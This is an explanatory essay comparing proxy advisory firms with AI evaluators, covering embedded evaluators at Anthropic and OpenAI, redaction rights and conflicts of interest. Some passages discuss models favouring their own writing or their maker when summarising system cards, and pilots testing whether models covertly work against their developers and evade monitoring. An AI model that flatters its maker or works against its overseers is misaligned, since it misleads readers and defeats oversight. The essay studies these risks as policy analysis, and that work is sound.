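Some investors, including hedge funds and firms that manage private wealth, have no duty to vote. *Optional Shareholder Voting* (Iliev and Lowry, 2026) found that only 44% of these managers vote on executive pay. Those with small positions tend to abstain or back management, while mutual funds tend to follow ISS. Freeing small investors from the duty to vote therefore probably wouldn't lead them to do their own research.

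Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), founded in 1985, and Glass Lewis, founded in 2003, supply most proxy advice. In 2021, ISS advised mutual funds holding 48% of the assets under advice, and Glass Lewis advised funds holding 42%, according to Shu's *The proxy advisory industry*.

Each adviser has had a benchmark policy of general rules for each kind of vote, which it updates every year after surveying investors. DLA Piper's *ISS and Glass Lewis release benchmark policy updates for 2026* (2025) reports that ISS published its American policy for 2026 on 25 November 2025 and applied it to meetings from 1 February. Analysts apply the rules to each company. Under one rule reported by the legal news site Mondaq, ISS opposes directors whose company left a shareholder's proposal off the ballot, unless the shareholder withdrew it or the SEC's staff or a court had sided with the company.

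The client receives the recommendation through an electronic voting platform, which the adviser may also run. The client can review each item or let the platform vote automatically.

### How much the advice moves votes

Shareholders usually vote as proxy advisers recommend, but this doesn't prove that the advisers influence them. ISS and the shareholders may independently object to a bad pay plan. Malenko and Shen (2018) described to the SEC a test they had published in 2016 that separates the two explanations.

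In 2010 and 2011, ISS screened companies by their shareholder returns before it judged their executives' pay. It examined a company more closely if its one-year and three-year returns were both below the median for its industry. Companies just below the cutoff were otherwise much like those just above it, but the closer examination raised their chance of a negative recommendation from 10% to 25%. Malenko and Shen could therefore attribute any sudden drop in shareholder support at the cutoff to the extra negative recommendations.

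They estimated that a negative recommendation reduced support by 25 percentage points. Falling below the cutoff changed the recommendation for only 15 in every 100 companies, so average support dropped there by just under four points. The researchers found no such drop in 2012, after ISS had abandoned the rule, or in votes on directors, to which the rule didn't apply. The estimate covers only pay votes at companies near the cutoff in those two years, though simpler comparisons gave similar figures for other companies and later years.

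Shu used a different method. Mutual funds file records of their votes with the SEC, and Shu could tell from the format which adviser had prepared each filing. When ISS opposed a director, its customers were 20 percentage points more likely to vote against that director than investors who didn't subscribe. The figure for Glass Lewis was 13 points. Because both groups voted on the same director, the director's merits can't explain the difference. But funds may pick an adviser they already agree with, which could explain some of it.

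The largest managers follow the advice much less. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at the biggest American companies, and they have their own research teams. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) cites figures from BlackRock's co-founder for 2016 and 2017, when ISS supported more than 70% of shareholders' proposals and four of the largest managers supported between 14% and 33%.

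Some investors, at the other extreme, automatically vote as their adviser recommends, which is called robo-voting. Paul Rose of Ohio State University identified 114 institutions, with $5 trillion in total assets, that agreed with one of the two advisers on at least 99.5% of items in 2020. High overall agreement can be misleading because about 95% of items are routine and rarely disputed. But even if all of an institution's disagreements fell among the disputed 5%, it still followed its adviser on at least nine in ten of those items.

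In a letter to the SEC accompanying *Proxy Advice Industry and Its Growing Influence* (2020), Shu estimated that the share of ISS customers voting automatically rose from 12% in 2006 to 23% in 2017. Convenience seems to be part of the reason. Among funds that paid for advice from both ISS and Glass Lewis, those using ISS's voting platform agreed with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those using Glass Lewis's platform agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often.

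### Whether following it helps shareholders

*Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (Iliev and Lowry, 2015) found that more than a quarter of funds relied almost entirely on ISS. Funds that did their own research earned higher risk-adjusted returns. Their research may not have caused the higher returns, because a well-run fund may be good at both voting and investing.

Larcker and colleagues examined whether the advisers' policies harmed companies. The advisers had already published their policies by 2011, when American law first required most listed companies to hold an advisory vote on executive pay. Among 2,008 companies, those that could expect a negative recommendation, and whose shareholders tended to follow ISS, were more likely to change their pay plans before the vote. On the day a company disclosed a change that suited the advisers, its shares did 0.44% worse on average than those of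 companies disclosing unrelated pay changes, a difference of $22 million for a company worth $5 billion.

Disney's case shows how directly this can work. On 2 March 2011, Disney urged shareholders to ignore a negative recommendation from ISS. On 18 March, it removed the feature ISS had objected to, and ISS changed its recommendation the same day.

Larcker and colleagues concluded that investors won't pay enough for research into what would suit each company, so advisers apply simple rules and boards give in to them. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that the fall in share prices could have other explanations. A company that suddenly changes its pay plan also reveals that it was worried about the vote, and investors may have been reacting to that.

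Other evidence is more favorable to the advisers. *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* found that their influence could raise a company's value when many small shareholders owned it, but neither helped nor hurt when shareholders had reason to do their own research. ISS reviews how a company talks to its shareholders when support in a pay vote falls below a set level. *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement* compared companies above and below that level. Those that were reviewed soon began talking to shareholders more and continued to do so. The advisers seem most useful where nobody else would have read the documents.

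### How good advice can lead to worse votes

Even an accurate and unbiased adviser can make shareholders' decisions worse. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) demonstrates this with a model in which each shareholder can research a proposal, buy the adviser's recommendation, do both or do neither, and the proposal is then decided by majority vote.

Suppose eleven funds have one vote each. A fund that does its own research is right 65% of the time, and the funds' mistakes are independent. The adviser is right 75% of the time.

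| What the eleven funds do | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All vote at random | 50% |
| All follow the adviser | 75% |
| Five follow the adviser, six do their own research | 77% |
| All do their own research | 85% |

Each fund is better informed if it buys the advice, but the group decides best if none of them buys it. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a vote, whereas funds that follow the same adviser all make the same mistake. In the third row, just five of the eleven funds follow the adviser, yet the other six can overrule a bad recommendation only if all six are right.

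A fund acting alone has no reason to prevent this. Its vote matters only when the others split evenly, and then it does best to use the more accurate source. It would also get only a small part of the benefit of its own research, with the rest going to everyone else.

The result depends on what the funds would do without an adviser and on how accurate the adviser is. If the funds would otherwise vote at random, an adviser that is right 75% of the time improves decisions a great deal. In the example, an adviser that is right more than 85% of the time beats independent research. Malenko and Malenko's conclusion for regulators is that cheaper advice helps when the adviser is very accurate, but can otherwise attract more followers and make decisions worse.

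Being paid by readers can also give an adviser a reason to bias its recommendations. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice*, by Malenko, Malenko and Spatt, models an adviser that gives everyone its recommendations but sells the detailed research behind them. Investors pay more for the research when a vote looks close, so the adviser profits from tilting its public recommendations against the side that is more likely to be right, while keeping the research it sells accurate. This result comes from a theoretical model, not from evidence about ISS.

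### What critics and defenders say

Companies complain that the advisers get facts wrong. The American Council for Capital Formation, a free-market think tank, found 107 company filings from 2016 to 2018 that disputed advisers' work. The companies alleged 39 factual errors and 51 analytical errors, and raised 49 other serious disagreements. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members buy this advice, replied that most of the alleged errors were disputes about method.

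Nobody knows how often proxy advisers make factual errors, because nobody has checked a random sample of their recommendations against the facts. Even if all 39 errors alleged over three years were real, that would be very few for firms that cover thousands of American companies. But the count leaves out errors that a company never noticed or didn't bother to contest.

A second complaint is that the advisers apply one set of rules to very different companies and clients. In 2024 the medical device maker AtriCure asked shareholders to protect its officers from some lawsuits, as Delaware law had recently begun to allow. ISS supported the proposal and Glass Lewis opposed it. Lux and colleagues object that Glass Lewis gave a single house view to about 1,300 clients, some of whom must have disagreed with it. They don't think either recommendation was plainly wrong.

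Defenders answer that clients choose the voting policy. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026), in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, used data from a major adviser and found that 80% of funds received customised recommendations. ECGI's *Custom proxy advice and the architecture of shareholder voice* notes that the customised recommendations differed from the benchmark on more than 20% of ballots. This seriously weakens the claim that funds simply obey ISS. A fund that votes automatically under a policy it wrote has made a decision, but only in general terms, and nobody at the fund may have looked at the particular company.

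Critics also accuse the advisers of pursuing political aims, especially on climate and diversity. Matsusaka and Shu (2022) offered suggestive evidence that ISS had slanted its advice under pressure from socially responsible investors, who wanted to influence the votes of investors that follow ISS automatically. If so, one group of paying readers captured the adviser at the expense of the rest. Shu's later work supports the more innocent explanation that advisers respond to their customers, because they were more likely to change a recommendation after many investors had disagreed with it. Critics who dislike what those customers want may see this responsiveness as capture.

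ISS's consulting business creates the conflict of interest most like the rating agencies'. ISS sells governance advice to the companies whose governance it judges, and says that a firewall separates the two businesses. The manufacturer Axcelis told the SEC that ISS had opposed its share plan shortly before the annual meeting and then offered to help it design alternatives. Garmin, which makes navigation devices, said that ISS gave it a poor assessment with little explanation and suggested that real guidance would require a large consulting fee.

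Tao Li's 2018 study is better evidence about ISS's recommendations in general than two complaints from aggrieved companies. Li compared ISS's recommendations before and after Glass Lewis, which did no such consulting, began covering a company. ISS became tougher on companies that were likely to be its consulting clients than on the others. Lux and colleagues infer that ISS had been lenient for commercial reasons.

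But ISS doesn't publish its client list, so Li had to treat the 1,000 largest companies as the likely clients. Large companies differ from small ones in other ways, and Glass Lewis's arrival may have put more pressure on ISS over companies that more investors were watching. Even so, the result fits the earlier evidence that a rival with different customers, such as the investor-paid credit rater Egan-Jones, makes a conflicted intermediary more careful.

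Defenders add that many of the advisers' critics are companies that would like the advisers to be weaker. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, has called the advisers' influence "undue". The advisers have also recommended votes against his pay and against his serving as both chief executive and chair. His motive suggests that companies would attack even an accurate adviser, though it doesn't make his criticism false.

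### The fight over who controls the advisers

In July 2020 the SEC adopted a rule that treated paid voting advice as proxy solicitation, the regulated business of asking shareholders for their votes. To avoid the full solicitation rules, advisers would have to disclose conflicts of interest, give companies their advice no later than clients got it, and make sure clients could see a company's reply. Shu had warned the SEC that replies would do little to correct errors, because the 23% of ISS customers who voted automatically wouldn't read them.

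In July 2022 a new majority at the SEC dropped the requirements about sharing advice and replies, but kept the rest. In 2024 one federal appeals court struck down that reversal and another upheld it. In July 2025 the appeals court in Washington ruled that giving clients advice they had paid for was not solicitation, which removed the legal basis for the SEC's approach. Lux and colleagues suggest that the SEC should ask Congress for new powers if it still wants to regulate the advisers.

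Opponents of the advisers were already using other means. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) describes most of the actions in this table.

| When | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Texas | Passed a law requiring advisers to justify and disclose advice that takes account of matters such as sustainability |
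| November 2025 | Federal Trade Commission | Reportedly began an antitrust investigation of ISS and Glass Lewis |
| December 2025 | President Trump | Ordered the SEC and other agencies to examine the advisers |
| From late 2025 | Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia | Sued ISS for allegedly putting sustainability above investors' returns |
| August 2026 | Justice Department | Withdrew a 1987 letter saying it had no plans to challenge ISS's business |

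The executive order accused the advisers of advancing "politically motivated" agendas, according to National Law Review's *Proxy Advisors in the Crosshairs* (2025). JD Supra's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Affecting Proxy Advisory Firms* explains that the order also told the SEC to enforce anti-fraud rules against the advisers and consider making them register as investment advisers.

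The advisers have won some of these disputes. A federal judge stopped Texas from enforcing its law against ISS and Glass Lewis, though not against other advisers. *Proxy Advisors* (2026) reports that the state responded in May with a separate consumer-protection suit. The Justice Department did not accuse ISS of breaking the law. In September, ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026) announced a court challenge to an SEC subpoena for millions of lines of data on how ISS's clients had voted.

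That demand may discourage the investors whose payments are supposed to keep a reader-funded adviser independent, because buying its advice could expose their votes to an unfriendly government.

### Replacing the adviser with software

In January 2026 the asset managers at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, two banks that together manage more than $7 trillion, announced that they would replace outside proxy advisers with their own systems, which rely heavily on AI. Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing a house recommendation from 2027. Clients will instead choose among perspectives such as "management-aligned" and "sustainability", according to the consultancy ICR. In September 2026 Glass Lewis merged with Clarity AI, which sells sustainability data and AI analysis (Dina, 2026, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*).

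The theoretical paper *How Proxy Adviser Competition Affects the Quality of Advice* predicts that competition makes advice cheaper but also leads advisers to move away from the centre and offer different slants. A single firm can offer similar variety through a menu of perspectives. The menu should suit investors who know what they want, but a client that picks "management-aligned" will seldom hear a reason to vote against management.

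Lux and colleagues think AI removes the original reason for buying advice, because software can now read thousands of filings and apply each investor's own policy. Broadridge, which distributes proxy votes, is developing a service that extracts the relevant data and is reportedly 95% accurate before any human check. If a decision depends on ten extracted facts and the errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. Human checking would raise that figure but bring back some of the cost.

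Software also doesn't guarantee independent opinions. If fifty managers run their policies on the same underlying model, and the model misreads a certain kind of pay plan, all fifty will make the same mistake. They would have replaced two advisers whose methods are partly public with a shared source of error that few people had noticed.

### What to expect if readers pay AI evaluators

Banks, insurers and other companies that use AI could jointly pay for evaluations, much as investors pay for voting advice. An evaluator funded this way wouldn't need fees from developers, but the history of proxy advice suggests it would have other problems.

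| What to expect | When it should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thin budgets | Readers can get the benefit without paying, or buy reports mainly to satisfy a rule | Subscribers pay for long, original tests of each model |
| One or two dominant firms | Evaluation has high fixed costs and an extra subscriber costs almost nothing | Several evaluators keep large shares for years |
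| Consulting for developers | Developers have more to spend than readers | Evaluators grow without selling to the companies they judge |
| Box-ticking | The evaluator publishes simple criteria that many readers follow | Developers improve as much on unannounced tests as on published ones |
| Political attack | Verdicts begin to cost developers sales | An influential evaluator goes years without lawsuits or hostile bills |

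The first problem would probably appear soonest. Two hundred companies paying $25,000 a year each would raise $5 million, half the annual budget of the American government's AI testing centre. An evaluator covering nine developers would have about $555,000 a year for each, minus whatever it spent on research useful to all of them.

Larcker and colleagues note that new entrants to proxy advice, including Egan-Jones, had failed to win a meaningful market share over the previous decade. If AI evaluation becomes concentrated in the same way, Li's findings on Glass Lewis suggest that two firms would still be better than one.

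A developer that learned it would lose marks for lacking a certain policy could publish one within days, as Disney changed its pay plan. That would be an improvement if the policy changed what the company did, but otherwise it would be box-ticking, which is easy to mistake for progress. An evaluator could tell the difference by keeping some of its tests secret and checking whether scores on those rose too.

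Companies that use AI have more reason than shareholders to pay for accurate advice about some risks. A shareholder's vote affects every other shareholder, but a bank that chooses an AI model for its own systems suffers most of the loss itself if the model leaks customers' data, so it has good reason to pay for accurate advice about leaks. It has much less reason to pay for research on whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, because it would bear only a tiny part of the harm. A reader-funded evaluator should therefore be strongest on reliability and security and weakest on catastrophic risk. This prediction would be wrong if subscribers willingly paid for detailed work on biological weapons or on how developers use their models internally.

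Readers might also stop checking for themselves. A company whose security team runs its own tests on a model could save money by cutting that work and buying a report instead. But if most companies relied on the same report, they would all miss any fault that the evaluator missed. Asking subscribers how much testing they did before and after signing up would show whether this was happening.

### Asking a chatbot to read its maker's report

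Many readers won't pay anyone, and will instead ask a chatbot to summarize a long system card. This costs almost nothing and is far better than not reading the card. But in some cases the chatbot's maker will also have written the card, so readers will be relying on a developer's product to interpret that developer's own disclosures.

In a 2024 study, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models can favour their own writing. They had models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries higher than summaries from other sources that human readers considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the preference grew.

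This preference may be partly deserved. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that stronger models often preferred their own answers to questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming because those answers were better. When a strong model was wrong, however, it was more inclined to stand by its mistake. In mathematics the right answer exposes such a mistake, but there is no right answer to check when judging whether a developer's argument for a "low" risk is convincing.

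These experiments tested older models and measured their preference for their own text, not for their maker. The two preferences could overlap if a model helps draft the card it later summarises. A developer could also make a model more flattering about the company, either deliberately or as a side effect of training it on the company's account of itself. Today's models may have no such bias, but a reader who sees only the summary couldn't tell.

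A summary can also mislead without favouritism. A model that condenses 186 pages into one has to drop nearly everything, and it will naturally keep what the document emphasises. Most coverage of Anthropic's August report did not lead with the lapse in its biological-weapons filters, and a chatbot's summary could easily do the same.

Researchers could measure this bias inexpensively, unlike bias in human evaluators. They could list the unfavourable findings in a set of system cards, have models from several developers summarise each card, and count how many of the findings each summary keeps. They could then swap the companies' names and repeat the test to see whether a model favours its maker or only the way its maker's cards are written. If models kept 70% of the unfavourable findings about rivals but only 60% of those about their own makers, about 350 findings of each kind would usually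 be enough to detect the difference, though researchers would need somewhat more if summaries tend to keep or omit findings from the same card together.

Until someone has done this, a reader can ask a rival's model for a second summary and look up any unfavourable finding that appears in only one summary. Funds that bought advice from both ISS and Glass Lewis could have compared the two in the same way, but many seem to have voted with the adviser whose platform they were using.

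## Can an AI evaluator that takes no fee still be captured?

Investors pay proxy advisers, so the advisers can risk annoying the companies they judge. METR can too, because donors fund it and it takes no fee from AI developers. But in the autumn of 2026, METR and several other evaluators agreed to work inside the developers' offices. An embedded evaluator's staff have access to a developer's internal models, data and employees, so they see far more than outsiders can. The evaluator also has more to lose if the developer ends the arrangement, which gives the developer a way to influence it without paying it.

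### The promises of September

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In a passage quoted by the blogger Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Amodei asked every leading developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so even if the others didn't. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day.

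Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of testing organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer. They asked for the access senior employees have when doing similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. A developer could request cuts for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. The signatories also wanted protection for evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continued after an unflattering report.

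Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged in it to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without giving any of them the same access as an employee.

OpenAI then published its own principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers often allow such a delay so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that a company judged a risk badly. At the end of September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators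 lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions.

### What the developers agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. It named two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early discussions with several more organisations. By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates. The open letter's criteria are stricter, and Accenture has trouble meeting them because it earns money from Claude, through a partnership with Anthropic announced in December 2025 to help large businesses adopt it.

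OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with two of OpenAI's pilots. Its sources are Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes Anthropic's terms; Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026); Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*; and Apollo's statements as Mowshowitz quotes them.

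| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and length | Six people, with a pledge of ongoing access | Six people for four months | Some staff for six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
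| Access | Laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the developer may cut | Material in narrow categories that it defined in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
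| What the evaluator may say about limits | Whether it thinks the cuts were justified | How the cuts affect its conclusions | What it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions |

METR will start its work at OpenAI with the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities, but only within the training run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to.

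Goodfire differs from other partners in that it will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might one day sell to a developer still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

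### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many AI safety researchers think the pilots fall far short of what OpenAI promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's own description of the access as "not comparable" to an employee's supports their view. OpenAI said the pilots fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

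In OpenAI's defence, it calls this a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader and deeper access in early 2027, though the two organisations haven't settled the details. Altman said on the day of the announcement that outside opinions on safety would become "increasingly important and valuable". A company that has never had outsiders in its offices may sensibly start with a few people and a narrow task.

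But even that narrow task may have shrunk. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. The limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models might act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behavior.

When no law obliges a developer to let evaluators in, the developer can largely set the terms of their access. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the September letter asking for access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Eight weeks later, Transluce accepted much less. That was probably a reasonable choice, because some access is better than none and Transluce told readers exactly what it had accepted.

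### How the terms affect what readers learn

A developer with a redaction right, the contractual power to remove material from an evaluator's published report, can mislead readers even if the evaluator is honest. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence, seven alarming and three reassuring, and the developer cuts six. If it cuts at random, readers will on average see about three alarming pieces and one reassuring one. If it cuts only alarming pieces, they will see one alarming piece and three reassuring ones.

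The evaluator's right to describe the cuts limits the damage. If a report reaches an alarming conclusion but the remaining evidence is mostly reassuring, the evaluator can tell readers that the missing material explains the mismatch. Readers then have to take the evaluator's word for what that material showed.

Apollo's terms forbid OpenAI from requesting cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Such a rule is hard to enforce, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential and the developer can give confidentiality as its reason. Anthropic's narrow categories are easier to police, because an outsider could at least argue about whether a particular sentence fits one of them. They include customers' data, communications with lawyers and information about its models' architecture.

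Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A fair argument for this rule is that an employee may be wrong about a project they know only in part. But suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, and no logs survive. Apollo would then need OpenAI's attestation to publish the fact. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions. Employees may also withhold information if they expect OpenAI to hear what they said.

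Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish anything about that model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly. The directors could therefore learn of a serious fault that customers and insurers don't know about.

OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Most companies would want to do this before showing outsiders their unreleased products. The same power would let a developer exclude a researcher who had embarrassed it, though there is no evidence that OpenAI has done so.

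### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is the fullest example so far of what an embedded evaluator can produce. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

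Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models. It relied on records and employees' statements about those models.

METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, which it doesn't always have, even in unpaid work. Anthropic could edit the summary that METR wrote in September for the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card. METR (2026) based that summary mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could also edit METR's later summary for Mythos 5.2.

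Most of the METR team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it.

Part of the evidence is a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

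METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means Anthropic's progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old pace. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An employee can run many more experiments without a similar increase in how fast the company's models improve.

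Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the cuts would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but said that the material had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research. The concern about helping competitors deserves some weight even from people who distrust Anthropic, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the race between developers. But this concern conflicts with Cotra's hope that rivals and outside scientists could learn from the evidence.

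METR, a specialist nonprofit, published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They also know that METR, which saw far more evidence than they can, thinks Anthropic has sped up a great deal and that AI is probably the main reason.

Readers can't check how METR got from an uncertain benchmark trend to its overall judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

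The result is also a weaker test of METR's independence than it may seem. METR published it two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. A finding that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before alarms people who worry about AI, but it may please potential investors. It also supported Amodei's public argument that AI was speeding up its own development. So Anthropic had less reason to resist this finding than it would have had if METR had found that its safeguards had failed.

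In this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it described in October. If METR's next report from inside the company still lacks most of its best evidence, the narrower categories will have made little difference.

### Friends, tokens and donors

Gyges thinks Amodei's comparison of METR to bank supervisors is absurd, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Each complaint has some basis, but they aren't equally good evidence of capture.

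METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, because an accountant who has lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest. METR's disclosure doesn't show how close the ties are or whether the METR staff who have them work on Anthropic. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would answer these questions.

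Friendship can help an evaluator learn things that no official document contains, and it doesn't have to lead to lenient verdicts. But it makes harsh verdicts unpleasant to give, and the evaluator may not notice the effect. Some supervisors at the New York Fed came to defer to the banks, even though they had legal authority that METR lacks.

METR's small size is a separate problem. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic. Even if it isn't captured, a team that small will miss things and has to rely more on the company's employees to tell it where to look.

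The third complaint is about tokens, the units of text by which AI companies meter the use of their models. METR confirms on its website that companies have provided access and tokens, which it uses for "evaluations, research, and engineering". Gyges thinks the tokens are worth millions of dollars but that METR would never resell them.

The three uses aren't equivalent. Free tokens for testing a developer's own model don't enrich METR, just as a manufacturer doesn't enrich a crash tester by lending it a car. Tokens for METR's own research and engineering reduce the money it has to raise. Suppose they save $40,000 a year for each of 35 employees, or $1.4 million in total. If four developers contribute equally, METR would lose $350,000 a year if one withdrew. If one developer provides nearly all of it, that developer has much more influence. METR could settle how the contributions are divided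 by publishing the value of what it receives from each company. In the assessment at Anthropic, it used the free tokens mostly for data analysis.

The complaint about METR's donors is the most complicated. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, and Gyges says its main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving supported the organisation from which METR later separated. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges says Coefficient Giving had financed that programme.

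Open Philanthropy once disclosed some of the personal connections. It stated, in a passage that appears in a forum thread started by Fowler, that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Daniela Amodei. The disclosure concerned a grant to OpenAI, so it confirms the relationships but is not evidence about METR.

Gyges suspects that the money went to RAND on the understanding that METR would receive it, but concedes that there is no proof. Even if the suspicion is right, the donors may not want METR to be lenient. A donor who owns part of Anthropic gains if METR's reports reassure the public, but may also fund AI safety groups out of fear of a catastrophe and want them to be strict. The chain of grants shows that people with a stake in Anthropic could have some influence over METR, but it is weak evidence that they have used it.

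This problem will probably grow. Anthropic's listing gives early investors and employees a way to sell their shares, and some of them are likely to donate part of the proceeds to AI safety work. An evaluator could then refuse every payment from Anthropic and still rely on donors whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price. Publishing donors' holdings in AI companies would at least let readers see how large that dependence was.

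### Jobs at the developer

An evaluator's staff may also hope to work for the company they are judging. METR's researchers earn nonprofit salaries, and a developer could pay them far more. That hope can affect a report even if the evaluator receives no fee or donation.

The best measurements of this effect come from credit rating agencies. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. They compared the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies and found that the analysts had favoured their future employers before they moved. They found no sign of similar favouritism towards the other companies those analysts rated.

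Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that the prospect of a job at an investment bank can go together with more accurate ratings. A bank may want to hire the most skilful analysts, and analysts can show their skill by getting ratings right.

These findings are compatible. A future employer may value both competence and kindness, and which one an analyst tries to show depends on what the employer can observe and who benefits. An AI developer would probably be glad to hire a researcher who had found a flaw its own staff had missed, so the hope of a job should encourage careful technical work. That hope should do more harm when the evaluator is deciding how to word an uncertain conclusion or how hard to fight a redaction, because no later event will prove that a stubborn researcher was right, and a manager may just remember someone who was difficult to deal with.

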